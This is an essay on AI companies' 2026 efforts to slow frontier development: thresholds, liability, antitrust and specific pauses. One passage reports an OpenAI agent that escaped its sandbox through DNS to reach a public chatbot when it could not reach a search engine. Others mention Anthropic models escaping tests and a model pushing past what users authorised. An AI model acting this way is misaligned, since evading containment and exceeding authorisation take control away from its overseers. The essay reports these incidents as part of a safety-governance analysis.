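A company has more options than any of its researchers. It can postpone a training run, keep a finished model off the market or let outsiders watch how it works. OpenAI and Anthropic tried all of these in 2026, which gives some evidence about whether a company can slow down alone and remain competitive.

### Deciding before customers are waiting

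Companies often have to judge whether a model is too dangerous when it is nearly finished and customers want it. Safety thresholds let a company make that decision earlier, under less pressure, by describing a dangerous ability and promising extra safeguards, or a pause, if a model reaches it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability in an area such as hacking needs strong safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development, because it could break into well-defended systems before it is released.

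A company can rewrite the thresholds it sets for itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Another proposal is therefore to give power to people who don't profit from faster development. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can choose most of its directors, who could refuse a release that investors wanted. But Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's board was also independent of investors when it fired Sam Altman in 2023, but it agreed to reinstate him within five days after the staff turned against it. Directors also can't act on a danger unless someone tells them about it.

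Outside evaluators working inside the company could help with that. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. A company has less to gain from cutting corners if outsiders are likely to notice. But evaluators can't order the company to stop, and if it chooses them and can dismiss them, they have some reason not to offend it.

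### Paying for the damage

Legal liability makes a company pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI law. Mowshowitz and Amodei both think liability is necessary but can't keep AI safe by itself.

In 1980 the legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out that under a "reasonable care" rule, a company that takes every reasonable precaution owes nothing, however many risky products it makes. Under *strict* liability it pays for any harm it causes, so it also has a reason to make fewer risky products. An AI company might then train dangerous models later or less often. Strict liability would therefore probably slow the race more than the reasonable-care rule Amodei supports.

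Neither rule deals well with a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested charging companies for near misses instead. When a small accident showed that a company had risked a much bigger one, a court could add damages for the bigger risk. Suppose an AI agent's break-in costs the victim $10 million, and the same carelessness had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm that nobody could ever collect is

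$10 trillion / 10,000 = $1 billion,

so the company would owe $1.01 billion. A jury would have trouble settling on 1 in 10,000, but even a rough figure would get executives' attention.

### Standards that rivals share

A careful company can lose customers to a careless one unless both must meet the same standards. Amodei hopes that competition for staff will spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

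Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some applicants praise a practice only to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of what recruits want. He also objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety. Amodei thinks a leading company has the most influence on safety, but he concedes in a footnote that the method still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. This weakens the argument that Anthropic has to stay in front for the sake of safety.

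OpenAI wants the companies to agree on their standards openly. In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

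They suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, its perplexity is

1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

A model that gives three correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means its uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is easy to compute and hard to dispute if every company uses the same text.

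Perplexity mostly tracks what a model learns in pretraining. Reinforcement learning, the source of much recent progress, can make a model far better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. So a company could stay within a perplexity limit while its agents became much more dangerous. Altman and Brockman may have seen this problem, since they also wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

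### When slowing down together is illegal

A verified pacing agreement would go further than shared safeguards. Each company would accept a limit on its speed because it could see that its rivals were doing the same. In October OpenAI argued in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that this would require companies to act together and governments to change the companies' incentives. Amodei likewise wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging".

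He was probably thinking of antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives who break it can go to prison, and their companies may have to pay customers three times the damage. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers said that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court replied that the law treats competition as good for the public, and that anyone who wanted an exception for an industry should ask Congress.

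AI companies might have a better case than the engineers if they agreed only on security measures. An agreement to release fewer models or delay them would be much riskier legally. Congress could grant an exemption, and it already lets the government shield some voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Without an exemption, the companies can still lobby together for a legal limit on their pace, ask the Justice Department in advance whether it objects to a plan, or slow down separately and say so in public. The law may be one reason the slowdown of 2026 consisted of essays and separate delays.

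### Five decisions to hold back

| 2026 | What the company held back | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | No end date | Use by selected organisations, and training of later models |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Smaller training runs and tests |
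| September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its newest models | At most about a month | ChatGPT and the service for outside developers |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given at the time | Sales of earlier models |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Sales and work on existing models |

Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations so they could repair their systems first, and promised up to $100 million in free use. The restriction cost Anthropic sales and gave defenders a head start, but development continued, and by the summer outside testers were working with a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

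OpenAI's August pause is the best example of a threshold working as intended. On August 7 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, had critical hacking ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). The attack on Hugging Face had already shown that OpenAI's test environments were weak. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened those environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold. By September 1 it had decided that Astra did reach the critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and by September 11 it had launched the model. The threshold delayed Astra by weeks and led to better safeguards, which is all OpenAI had said it would do.

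*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), published on September 11, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The next day Amodei published his call for a slower pace. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also called for a slower pace. Berkowitz noted that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, which gives Musk a reason to be friendly. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought Amodei was arguing for an end to open models and for concentrating power in Anthropic. The calls didn't commit anyone to stop training, and only the promises about evaluators were specific enough to check.

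OpenAI paused training frontier models again later that month because of another escape. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (2026), an agent that was meant to look up information found on September 20 that it couldn't reach a search engine. It got out through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. In July, OpenAI's own alert had come days after the break-in, so the work done in August had apparently improved detection. But OpenAI still couldn't reliably prevent escapes, since the agent's training already penalised them and it escaped anyway.

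OpenAI decided never to restart the training run involved, which meant discarding some expensive work. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which is useful but becomes a problem when a task requires something the user didn't authorise. On October 23 OpenAI said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

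Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. The pause may have hurt OpenAI less than this suggests. Customers could still use ChatGPT, and chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers instead. That could have helped OpenAI, which was so short of computing power in September that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan.

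Anthropic's November delay is different because, by the company's account, no accident caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, before it trained anything stronger. Anthropic moved the training run from November to January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work by late September, according to 北京商报.

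### How long one company can wait

OpenAI launched Astra within weeks of its August pause, and in September it still had more demand than it could serve. Its second pause lasted about a month at most. This is fairly good evidence that a company can stop for a few weeks without dropping out of the race.

There is little sign that the pauses slowed the industry as a whole. At the end of November Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster". In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals also slow down, but by less. Anthropic did hold back some work, and 北京商报 reported in September that the company had paused non-essential training. But Anthropic did so because its own models had escaped from tests, not in response to OpenAI's pauses.

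One commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why Anthropic might ask for a joint slowdown but refuse to stop alone. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first, but only 60% if a rival does. By stopping, Anthropic would lower the chance to 60%. The same numbers show when a *delay* would be worthwhile. Let *g* be the number of percentage points that the extra safety work adds to Anthropic's 80%, and *q* the chance that the delay lets a rival finish first. The delay helps if

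(1 − *q*)(80 + *g*) + 60*q* > 80, which simplifies to *g* > 20*q*/(1 − *q*).

If a six-week delay carries a 10% chance of losing the race, the safety work needs to make Anthropic's AI only about 2.2 percentage points more likely to be safe to break even. If a year's delay carries a 50% chance, the work has to add 20 points, which would mean making the AI perfectly safe. These numbers are invented, but they fit what the companies did, which was to accept delays of a few weeks and ask for an agreement before going further.

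The calculation depends on Anthropic being right that it is 20 points safer than its rivals. If they were equally careful, Anthropic could wait without any loss of safety. OpenAI's leaders presumably think their own company is safer, and the two companies can't both be right.

The pauses were also best suited to problems that engineers knew how to fix, such as a leaky test environment or a missing monitor. Nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and six weeks is unlikely to be enough to find out. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. In his November essay, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He is counting on a law to bring about a delay of years. He proposes that Congress require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded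 evaluators. He also wants it to set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and to control the pace of frontier development as a whole.

### What stands in the way

The stock market makes a long delay harder. Karpf points out that before its share sale, Anthropic was boasting of a possible $30 trillion market. A two-year delay might ruin that story, though a six-week one would hardly affect it. Once Anthropic is listed, it will have to report its results every quarter to shareholders who didn't invest for the sake of its mission.

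The White House has been more willing to encourage safety than to enforce it. Its September accord supported outside evaluators but didn't limit the speed of AI development, and the treasury secretary had already ruled out a pause because China wouldn't join one. The administration has since set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei's essay praises. The hotline could help contain an accident, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down.

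Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. But Anthropic is using part of the delay to protect its model weights, and a thief who copied them could eliminate the lead immediately. Some restraint therefore makes sense even for someone who cares only about beating China. The chip controls Amodei wants would make a longer delay safer. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

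It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a delay is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Someone replied that a fake pause would be an outrageous lie and that an employee would expose it. Investors could also sue if a company about to sell them shares had invented the delay. These are decent reasons to believe the delay is real, but they are weaker evidence of how much it changed, because only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started.

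The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check this by looking at the company's plans and how it was using its chips. A pacing agreement would require the same access at every company that signed it, and someone with the power to act on the evaluators' findings. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't specify who would do the checking or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.
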